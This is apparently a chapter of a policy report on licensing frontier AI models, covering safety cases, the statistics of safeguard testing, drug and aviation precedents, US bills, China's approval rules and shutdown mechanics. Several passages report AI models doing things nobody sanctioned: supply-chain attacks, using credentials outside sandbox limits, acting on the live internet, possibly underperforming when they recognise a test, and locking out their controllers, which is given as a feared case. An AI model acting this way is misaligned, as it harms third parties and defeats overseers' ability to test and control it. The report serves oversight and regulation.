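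Tests of what a model does unprompted are especially hard to interpret. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks outside the scope of its assigned task, in a simulation with the cyber classifiers switched off. Such attacks reach a target by corrupting software that the target uses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval.

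OpenAI's own simulation seemed to show the opposite. Across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Both results may be right, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI's simulation gave it an obstacle and an opportunity. A licensing office would need both kinds of test and should not average their results, because a catastrophe is more likely to come from an unusual situation.

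### A safety case for one risk

A safety case uses evidence about a model to argue that it is safe enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes, requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The developer breaks the broad claim into smaller, testable ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this for the risk that people will use a model to cause large-scale harm.

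In a much smaller example with invented numbers, a developer claims that offering its model online adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 people a year will seriously try to use the model for an attack | Police records, flagged accounts | People whom nobody has noticed |
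| Without safeguards, the model would add at most 1 in 1,000 to each person's chance of success | Capability tests, trials with novices | Too small a trial, or better tools |
| Safeguards stop 99.5% of these people | Adaptive jailbreak tests | A method of attack that nobody tried |
| Nobody can steal the weights | Security tests, access records | An employee who helps the thief |

The yearly risk is 20 × 1/1,000 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000, so the model just passes. If the safeguards stop only 99%, the risk is 2 in 10,000 and the model fails.

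If somebody publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone, the 99.5% figure no longer applies while the jailbreak works. If the 20 people are spread evenly over the year, one month of exposure adds about 17 in 10,000 to the risk, far above the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to block the jailbreak within about two days, and even that would leave no room for any other risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses one month as an arbitrary placeholder for a developer's reaction time. In the invented case, shortening that time would improve safety far more than blocking another 0.1% of test prompts, though this is hard to see from a list of test scores.

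A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006, a fuel leak caused a fire on a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote and checked it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated much of the work as paperwork. An AI developer that needs a license to launch its product will have at least as strong a reason to assume the product is safe and then look for arguments to support that conclusion.

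Inspectors can challenge a developer's safety case by looking for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine its argument. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes whether the developer has sought evidence against its claim, and whether its separate safety cases rest on compatible assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases for rarely treating them as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life. A license should therefore require the developer to reopen its safety case when the model gains new tools or a serious incident contradicts one of the claims.

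### Four possible standards

The hypothetical safety case assumed a limit of 1 in 10,000. Somebody has to choose that limit or another standard, and the choice can determine whether a model is judged safe enough.

The least demanding test is whether the developer has followed its own framework. Singer and colleagues defend California's version as a way to use the companies' expertise while producing evidence for later policy. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. But a developer that writes its own threshold also interprets it. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher score would have triggered it. Without a stated score, an inspector can't check whether the developer applied the threshold correctly.

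A fixed capability limit would forbid any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, whatever its safeguards. This avoids relying on safeguards that testers keep bypassing, but it would also keep useful models off the market, including those that defenders use to find software flaws. Crossing OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, triggers stronger safeguards but does not rule out release. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra satisfied its framework, but the model would have failed a law that set a hard limit at the same level.

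Nuclear and aviation regulators use numerical risk limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of operation. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such figures partly from records of how often pumps, valves and sensors fail, but no comparable records exist for people who might misuse an AI model. China already uses numerical pass marks for AI services, but these mostly apply to the content of answers.

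Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is the only one of the four standards that counts benefits such as curing diseases in a model's favor, which makes it attractive in principle, but the developer will supply most of the forecasts of those benefits. The definition also does not require a developer to take a cheap extra precaution once the benefits exceed the risk, whereas British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The bill does not specify whether the inspector should count all of a model's benefits or only those that models already on sale do not provide.

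The invented model has safeguards that stop 99% of attackers and a yearly risk of 2 in 10,000. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is 0.2 lives a year. Suppose the model's medical research is also expected to save 50 lives a year.

| Standard | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | Safeguards stop at least 95% of attackers, as the company promised | Pass |
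| Fixed capability limit | No meaningful help with biological weapons, even with safeguards off | Fail |
| Numerical risk limit | At most 1 in 10,000 per year | Fail |
| FRONTIER Act | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Pass: 50 lives against 0.2 |

Two changes can reverse the last two results. If the safeguards stop 99.6% of attackers, the yearly risk falls to 0.8 in 10,000 and the model meets the numerical limit. If, at that lower risk, an attack would kill a million people, the expected loss is 80 lives a year and the model fails the FRONTIER Act's test. The numerical limit in this example covers only how often an attack happens, so a law that used it would need stricter limits for larger disasters.

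A licensing law could reasonably combine these standards. A capability threshold would determine which models need a full safety case, and a numerical limit would set how strong that case has to be. Benefits could still matter when the risk is near the limit, but even a forecast of large benefits should not excuse a risk that the developer could cheaply reduce.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p in each attempt. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. The last column of the table uses $168 per trial, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

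| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in a million attempts | Cost at $168 per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $504,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $5.04 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $504 million |

A frontier developer could easily run 30,000 trials, but even if none failed, the result would be compatible with 100 failures in a million attempts. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so 300 trials with one failure give a bound of about 1.6%. The developer may want to fix that failure and report the other 299 trials as clean. The inspector should ask for a fresh set of trials, because the developer has changed the safeguard and knows which prompts the old set contained.

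The larger problem is that the prompts may not be independent. If 30,000 prompts consist of 300 variations on each of 100 ideas, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the test has only 100 independent trials. The bound is then about 3%, which is 300 times weaker than if all the prompts were independent.

Real attackers also look for the model's weakest point instead of choosing prompts at random. They learn from refusals and share what works, so one published jailbreak can turn a single failure into thousands. The 3/n bound works fairly well for side effects in a drug trial, because patients do not cooperate to find the most harmful way to take the drug. For AI misuse, it applies only to prompts like those in the test. An inspector should treat it as a minimum check and rely more on what skilled attackers can achieve with a realistic budget.

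### Models that recognize tests

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in normal use, and that assumption has become weaker. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported in 2025 that Anthropic could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained its low rates of deception. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, voiced suspicions of a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

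Good results are ambiguous when a model may recognize that it is being tested. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside its limits in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much better behaved, or it may partly be better at recognizing the test. Probably both contributed, but the percentages alone can't show how much each did. AISI likewise names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results.

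Models that recognize when they are being tested could also perform differently on capability tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while the outside assessor Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model underperformed because it recognized that it was being tested, but ordinary differences between the tests could also explain the results.

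METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehavior somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether it had would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a test of the finished model does not provide. OpenAI now cautions in its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

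### Tests that reached real companies

Testing a model's dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, as it did at Hugging Face in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet.

Government testers at AISI had the same problem when they ran cyber challenges 122 times with several models between July 25 and 28. In 10 of those runs, AISI reported, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, the model created an account on the software platform GitHub and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to help it, as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according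 to its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

At a rate of ten in 122, or about 8%, a 300-trial test would produce some 25 runs with unsanctioned actions unless the testers contained them. A license that required more testing would therefore need rules for the test itself, such as cutting off the internet, watching the agents live and having somebody ready to stop them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI was building new network controls and real-time monitoring. AISI also ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The router error in Zero Energy did no damage outside the simulation, but it shows that even specialists with five months to prepare can misconfigure a network.

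### Licensing without certainty

Other regulators also grant licenses under uncertainty, though an opponent of licensing could fairly object that an office with evidence this weak would be guessing. International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should receive a drug intended for long-term use before regulators approve it. By the 3/n rule, a trial of that size could miss a side effect that strikes 1 in 500. Showing by testing alone that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation regulators rely instead on backup systems and on strict rules for how engineers write and check the software. The US government had licensed dozens of commercial reactors before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made the first thorough estimate of their accident probabilities.

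Those regulators could accept some uncertainty partly because other protections limited the damage from a mistake. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug. When about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, although perhaps too late. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the same doubt about a model's abilities should count more heavily against publishing its weights than against offering it as a service.

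Without a license requirement, the uncertainty would remain and the company would decide what to do about it. In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model that became GPT-6 Astra, and strengthened its controls before it had a firm answer. When there is serious doubt about a model, a licensing office could likewise treat it as dangerous until the developer resolves that doubt. This would delay some harmless models, with the longest delays in areas where the science of testing is least developed.

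The office should also expect its evidence to go out of date. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's will probably appear during 2027. It now advises organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely obsolete. A safety case for a frontier model is unlikely to stay valid for longer than those analyses did.

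## Granting, conditioning or refusing approval

After the inspection, the licensing office can approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with limits on who may use it and for what. It must decide on evidence that is incomplete and will soon be out of date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made decisions of this kind since 1938, and most proposals for approving AI models borrow from its procedure or from aircraft certification.

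### Deadlines, silence and the person who signs

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections that contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then passed a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the law let a company start selling if the FDA did not refuse within 60 days.

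Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide from general sale in the United States by repeatedly declaring its application incomplete. When the American manufacturer applied in September 1960, an application counted as approved if the FDA did not respond before the review period ended. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor, and each time she declared the application incomplete, the period restarted. Late in 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia connected the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress extended the review period to 180 days and, more importantly, stopped treating silence as approval.

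An AI license should follow the 1962 rule. Otherwise a developer could get a dangerous model approved by sending an overworked office more evidence than it could read in time. But if no answer means refusal, the office can block a model forever without giving a reason. The usual American remedy is to let the applicant ask a court to order the agency to decide, though the court doesn't tell it what to decide. An AI statute could also refund the application fee for each missed deadline. This would put some pressure on the office without causing approvals to cluster just before the deadline, as they do at the FDA.

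The deadline would have to be much shorter than for drugs. The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application for a drug with a new active ingredient, or within six months for a priority drug. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in one autumn. Sixty days, with one extension for a reason given in writing, would be more realistic, but feasible only if inspectors had already followed the model through training.

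Who makes the final decision also matters. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, but the Secretary of Health and Human Services overruled it. A federal judge found in 2013 that her decision had been politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. Political pressure could be greater over a frontier model, which can be worth billions of dollars to its developer and may answer questions about the president. Congress could reduce the risk of political interference by giving the decision to a commission whose members serve fixed terms, or at least by requiring any political official who overrules the technical staff to publish the reasons.

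### Widening access in stages

The FDA lets a drug reach more people as the evidence improves. A company that wants to start human trials must tell the agency and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 100 people and are mainly meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials often involve 300 to 3,000. The company applies to sell the drug only after these trials.

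A license for a frontier model could widen access in a similar way.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Contained testing | Test staff, on an isolated network | What the model can do without safeguards |
| Internal use | The developer's staff and agents | How it behaves in real work under monitoring |
| Limited release | Vetted customers | Accidents, unexpected uses, effects of new tools |
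| Public service | Anyone with an account | How real attackers try to misuse it |
| Published weights | Anyone, permanently | Too late to change the decision |

*Certified Safe* proposes giving a deployment card to each finished model that meets all the requirements agreed during training. The card would set out the conditions of legal use and how to keep the model safe afterwards. It might limit the model to customers whose identity the developer has checked, require the developer to monitor agents that run for longer than an hour, or bar the developer from publishing the weights.

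A regulator can use conditions to approve a product it would otherwise refuse. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered pharmacies could dispense it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. A model too dangerous for the public could likewise be acceptable for hospitals or for companies that repair software flaws.

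The comparison with drug trials does not hold for the limited release. Side effects in a phase 3 trial are a fair guide because the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, but vetted customers do not resemble terrorists or criminal hackers. If a model causes no harm when 50 banks and software companies use it, the office has learned something about accidents but very little about deliberate misuse. The better reason for a limited release is to give defenders time, for instance to repair the flaws a model finds before attackers can use the model.

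### The cost of waiting

A regulator can wrongly approve a dangerous product or wrongly delay a safe one. Reducing one error usually increases the other, unless the tests improve. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if the office approves it anyway, s the share of dangerous models that further testing would catch, and B the monthly benefit of a safe model. Delaying approval for d months of further testing is worthwhile if

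q × s × L > (1 − q) × B × d.

The table gives the longest delay worth accepting if a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, approving a dangerous model would cost $100 billion, and a safe model would bring benefits of $200 million a month. The last column assumes that a limited release during the delay provides 30% of the benefit and adds no risk.

| Share of dangerous models that the tests catch | No release during the delay | Limited release during the delay |
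|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 months | 0.7 months |
| 50% | 2.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 4.5 months | 6.5 months |

The quality of the tests matters more here than the staged release. With poor tests, even a fairly large risk of catastrophe justifies only about two weeks' delay, because the office would probably approve the dangerous model anyway. In that case, the office would do better to focus on conditions that limit the damage. The result also depends on the 1% figure, for which nobody has a reliable estimate.

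Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had more press coverage and richer patient organizations. Patients waiting for a drug can thus become visible to regulators, though people often assume that regulators err toward delay because they see only the victims of bad drugs. An AI office would hear from a well-funded developer and its customers about each week of delay. Future victims of a catastrophe have no organization, so the pressure may well favor approving too much before the first serious disaster, and it could quickly reverse afterward.

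### Refusals, appeals and changed models

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter that lists the deficiencies and, where possible, recommends how to correct them. The company can submit new evidence or ask for a hearing, and can appeal a final refusal to a federal appeals court. For decades the FDA treated these letters as confidential, so investors and doctors usually had only the company's account of the decision. It began publishing the letters in bulk in July 2025.

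An AI office could give its reasons more precisely if it had agreed on the requirements beforehand. It could write, for example, that the developer promised to block a new jailbreak within two days but took nine in the trial. But requirements agreed during training may not cover a danger that appears later. The Federal Aviation Administration adds "special conditions" when its existing rules do not adequately cover a novel aircraft feature. An AI office would need the same power, with a duty to explain why the original requirements were not enough.

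Some reasons for refusal would be dangerous to publish, such as the method a tester used to get a model to design a pathogen. The regulator should give the developer the full reasons and publish a version without the dangerous details. On appeal, judges could read those details in private under security clearance procedures, as American courts already do with classified evidence. The refusal should stay in force during the appeal, since the developer could otherwise release the model before the court rules and make the ruling irrelevant.

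A license also has to specify when a modified model counts as a new one. Developers adjust models constantly, and reviewing every adjustment would take all of the licensing office's time. The FDA sorts changes to an approved drug by how much they could affect safety or quality. A company must wait for approval before making a major change, can make some moderate changes after 30 days' notice, and reports minor ones once a year. It can also strengthen a warning on the label immediately and seek approval afterwards.

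That last rule would be especially useful for AI. A developer that discovers a jailbreak should be able to tighten its safeguards the same day. It should have to wait before it loosens them, gives the model a new tool such as unrestricted internet access, or trains it further in biology or hacking. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance, and the manufacturer then needs no new decision for changes that follow the plan. A frontier developer could use such a plan for routine updates, with specified tests before each one.

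Small changes can add up to a different product. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate, so much of the review concerned changes since the previous version. An AI office should therefore require a full decision after a fixed period, perhaps a year, even if every update since the last one was minor.

### Whether the drug model fits AI

Carpenter himself doubts that Congress could simply copy the FDA. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which he wrote with Carson Ezell, defines approval regulation as a minimum of required experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They find that this approach fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. A drug is a fixed substance for a stated disease, but it is hard to say where an AI product begins and ends when one company trains the model, another modifies it and a third connects it to tools.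 Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms, and the harms can spread beyond the person who chose to use the product.

The last problem is a reason to control release more strictly, even if the FDA's methods do not suit it. The first problem is more serious, because an office could approve a model together with its safeguards and a list of permitted tools but could not foresee every system customers would build around it. Carpenter and Ezell recommend that governments learn from milder rules and better tests first, though they do not conclude that approval is impossible.

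Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly Stanford lawyers and computer scientists, raised a broader objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argued that licensing proposals aim for goals such as safety, fairness and privacy without agreed ways to measure them, and that some of these goals conflict. Keeping less information about a model's users, for example, protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to trace. They also asked who in government would have the necessary expertise, and how an agency would stop its scope from growing to cover most software. Licensing can also protect established companies, which can afford to apply, from new ones that cannot.

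Supporters of licensing can answer the objection about conflicting goals fairly well by licensing only for catastrophic risk and leaving fairness and privacy to other laws. Computing and spending thresholds keep the scope small, at least for a few years. *Certified Safe* adds that the pool of models is small because dangerous ones are so expensive to train. It also argues that developers know far more about their models than the government does, and that an approval requirement would force them to share what they know. This resembles Carpenter's argument about drugs in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA. Companies run large, expensive trials mainly because the agency can refuse approval, so this power produces evidence even when the agency seldom uses it.

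There is no equally good answer yet on measurement. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments among its five main challenges, and urgently recommends better evaluation techniques. It also cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths from 2010 to the paper's publication in 2024. (A midair collision near Washington killed 67 people the following January.) The earlier record depended on decades of crash investigations, and nobody wants to rely on accidents to learn about frontier AI.

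### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, introduced a more cautious bill on September 29, 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, weights and details of the model's design. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying.

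The program must "offer" tests and give each participant a report on the risks it finds. No clause makes release depend on the results, sets a pass mark or lets the Secretary of Energy refuse a model. A developer could apparently release its model the day after a report of serious risks, as long as it had answered every request for information. The text is therefore weaker than the mandatory testing before release that supporters and critics often describe.

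The bill does not define "participate", so the department could adopt a stricter reading and argue that a developer that releases a model during testing has stopped participating. Since the tests have no deadline, that reading would let officials delay a release indefinitely without making a decision, and the bill provides no appeal within the department. A smaller problem is that the ban has no separate effective date, so it could apply for up to 90 days before there is a program to join.

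The deployment ban covers only models that leave the developer's custody, including open-weight ones. But a company counts as a developer once it starts a training run of a covered model for commercial use, so the duty to supply information, with its daily fine, may begin before release. This would give the department more power over internal systems than the ban alone.

The tests would look for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, deception of the model's operators, and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labor markets. Guha and colleagues worried about mixing goals in this way. Laboratory tests of a single model can check whether it deceives its operators, but not how it will affect the labor market.

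The bill leaves licensing for later. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on its test results. It would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing before licensing makes sense because the tests are still poor, but Congress would have to act a second time, and probably quickly.

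*Review* (2025), a commentary on the policy blog Chemical Facility Security News, concludes that the bill gives the department no formal oversight power, but that its penalties make it regulation in practice. Its author was certain that the bill would grow into active regulation. He also noted that it provides no new money, which makes a program of classified tests by expert hackers hard to imagine. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on the bill since its referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

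### The Sanders-Casar bill

Besides banning superintelligence and pausing AI, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Sanders and Casar on September 23, 2026, would create the strictest licensing system in any current American bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a company would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department's rules would require companies to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. So a developer would need both a company license and an approval for each model.

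The pause would come first and begin at once. It would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025. Stan reports that the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could manipulate both conditions, for example by leaving posts vacant to prolong the pause or declaring a small office fully staffed to end it. Even a willing president would have trouble finding enough staff, because few people can evaluate frontier models. A fixed end date that Congress could extend would be harder to abuse, though it might arrive before the rules were ready.

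Some models could never get approval because the bill bans superintelligence outright. The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity. A model that equaled a competent professional in many fields could have fallen under the first definition but would probably fall outside the second.

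The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion, read literally, may cover every capable language model, since any of them can write a convincing lie on request. The department would have to interpret the list narrowly or ban much of what is already on sale.

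An earlier Sanders bill, which would freeze the construction of AI data centers, has a similar structure. The freeze would end only after Congress required approval of AI products for "safety and effectiveness", according to Legisletter's *S. 4214*. The phrase comes from drug law, where effectiveness means that a drug works for a stated disease. A general-purpose model has no stated disease, and customers can judge for themselves whether it is useful, so an AI license has little need for an effectiveness test.

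Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article, accepts that the dangers are serious but objects to letting a single cabinet department decide which models may proceed. Cabinet secretaries serve at the president's pleasure, so political interference is a real danger whichever party holds the White House. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors to Roll Call but wanted a more measured approach. The bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The new Democratic majorities improve its chances of a hearing, but President Trump would almost certainly veto it.

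### How China approves AI services

China already decides on hundreds of such applications. Under its 2023 filing rules for public generative AI services, a company first assesses its own service and prepares a file on its training data, blocked keywords, test questions and results. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration checks the file and tests the service. The national office then reviews the case and may test the service again before issuing a filing number. A company that only builds an application on someone else's approved model usually goes through a shorter provincial registration.

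China's cybersecurity standards committee published the pass marks in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024. A national standard with the same general approach took effect in November 2025.

| What the 2024 document tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
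| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The document lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others include discrimination, infringement of copyright and privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the marks measures whether a model can break into a network or escape its operators' control.

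The pass marks would also be far too lenient for such dangers. A service can pass the third test with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for insults or false advertising, but a single complete answer about making a nerve agent could be enough for an attacker. The last test is worth copying, however, because it penalizes a service for refusing harmless questions. Without it, a developer anxious for approval would have a strong incentive to make its service refuse them.

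The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and it has since added more. Baidu's Ernie Bot, among the first, had been open mainly to invited users since March 2023 and became available to the general public that August, once Baidu had approval. Applicants have commonly waited for months. The authorities publish the services they accept, but not how many they turned away or why. China has shown that a government can make companies wait for approval and still have a large AI industry, but not that an office can judge catastrophic risk at that speed.

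### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up the voluntary review before release. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said that the government had requested the limit and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In early August, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework required by the June order but did not publish it.

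The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the source of this chronology, argues that these steps amount to a license without any law behind it. It says OpenAI agreed to the request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The center, a liberal think tank that often criticizes the president, infers this motive from the timing. OpenAI could also have wanted to keep the government's goodwill, or have shared some of its concern about hacking.

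The administration cites the order's text to argue that participation is voluntary, that the government made a request, and that the order creates no power to forbid a release. This describes the order correctly but leaves out the export controls, which did not need the order's authority. A developer that has watched the government remove a competitor's models has reason to doubt that the next request is voluntary.

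GPT-5.6 received something much like a conditional approval. The government limited who could use it, and OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to widen access, though refusing to wait would have broken no licensing law. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of this case, but one well-documented release is weak evidence of a standing system in which every frontier developer needs permission.

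The lack of procedure is the more important difference from a real license. GPT-5.6 had no published standard to meet, and OpenAI had no deadline for a decision and no written decision to appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly favor a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model, though it does not claim that either happened. It suggests that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

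These events weaken a common argument against licensing, that developers could release what they like if there were no statute. In the summer of 2026 there was no statute, and the White House or the Commerce Department intervened in releases by telephone instead. Companies that dislike formal approval might still prefer a rule that requires the government to decide by a deadline and give its reasons.

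In September, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that Trump planned to form an AI Force and appoint an AI czar to lead federal policy. Neither would by itself give the government legal power to refuse approval for a model, though a czar might make it clearer whom a developer has to ask. Once the Democratic majorities take over in January, their committee chairs can subpoena the August framework and question the officials who cleared GPT-5.6.

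## Ordering a model restricted or shut down

A licensing office could suspend or revoke a model's license if someone finds a jailbreak after approval or the model behaves in a way that no test revealed. Several current laws and bills would let officials stop a model that never needed a license, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department did so without a statute written for that purpose.

### What can be switched off

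A company runs a model by loading copies of its weights onto chips in a data center and sending requests to those copies. A shutdown normally stops the copies or cuts off the people and programs that use them. The weights stay in storage, so the company can restart the model later.

| What stops | Who has to act | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | The developer and any cloud companies that also sell the model | Internal use and training |
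| One customer, feature or kind of request | The developer, through its accounts and filters | Service for everyone else |
| Internal use | The developer's engineers | The stored weights |
| A training run | The developer or the owner of the data center | Saved copies of the unfinished model |
| The stored weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Nothing, if nobody missed a copy |

Public access is the easiest to stop, and a developer can also restrict it partly. The AI Kill Switch Act from the U.S. House of Representatives mentions slowing the model's responses, disabling one capability and moving users to an earlier version.

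Internal use is harder to stop. AI agents may be working under many accounts, changing code or starting other programs. Engineers have to halt the agents, cancel their passwords and keys, and look for anything they left running. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats as science fiction the fear that a rogue AI could change the passwords on its own servers and lock out its controllers. The fear may be exaggerated, but somebody should still be able to cut the power or the network connection from outside any system the model can reach. This precaution is simple, though only a partial remedy.

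Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a pause delays them but loses little of the work already done. Anyone who has a saved copy can run it, so an order that stops training should cover the copies too.

Deleting a model's weights is the only step that cannot be undone, and it would also destroy evidence of what went wrong. The Kill Switch Act would therefore require a developer under an order to preserve the weights and the model's operating records. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict development, deployment and internal use but does not list storage, so the Secretary apparently could not order a developer to delete anything.

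Any sudden shutdown would also harm customers, since software built around one model may fail or work worse with another. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to notify users as far as practicable. Homeland Security would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move operations to a backup system. The FRONTIER Act has no such duties, but the Secretary could restrict a model only for certain users or purposes, which could let hospitals, for example, keep using it.

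### Why published weights cannot be recalled

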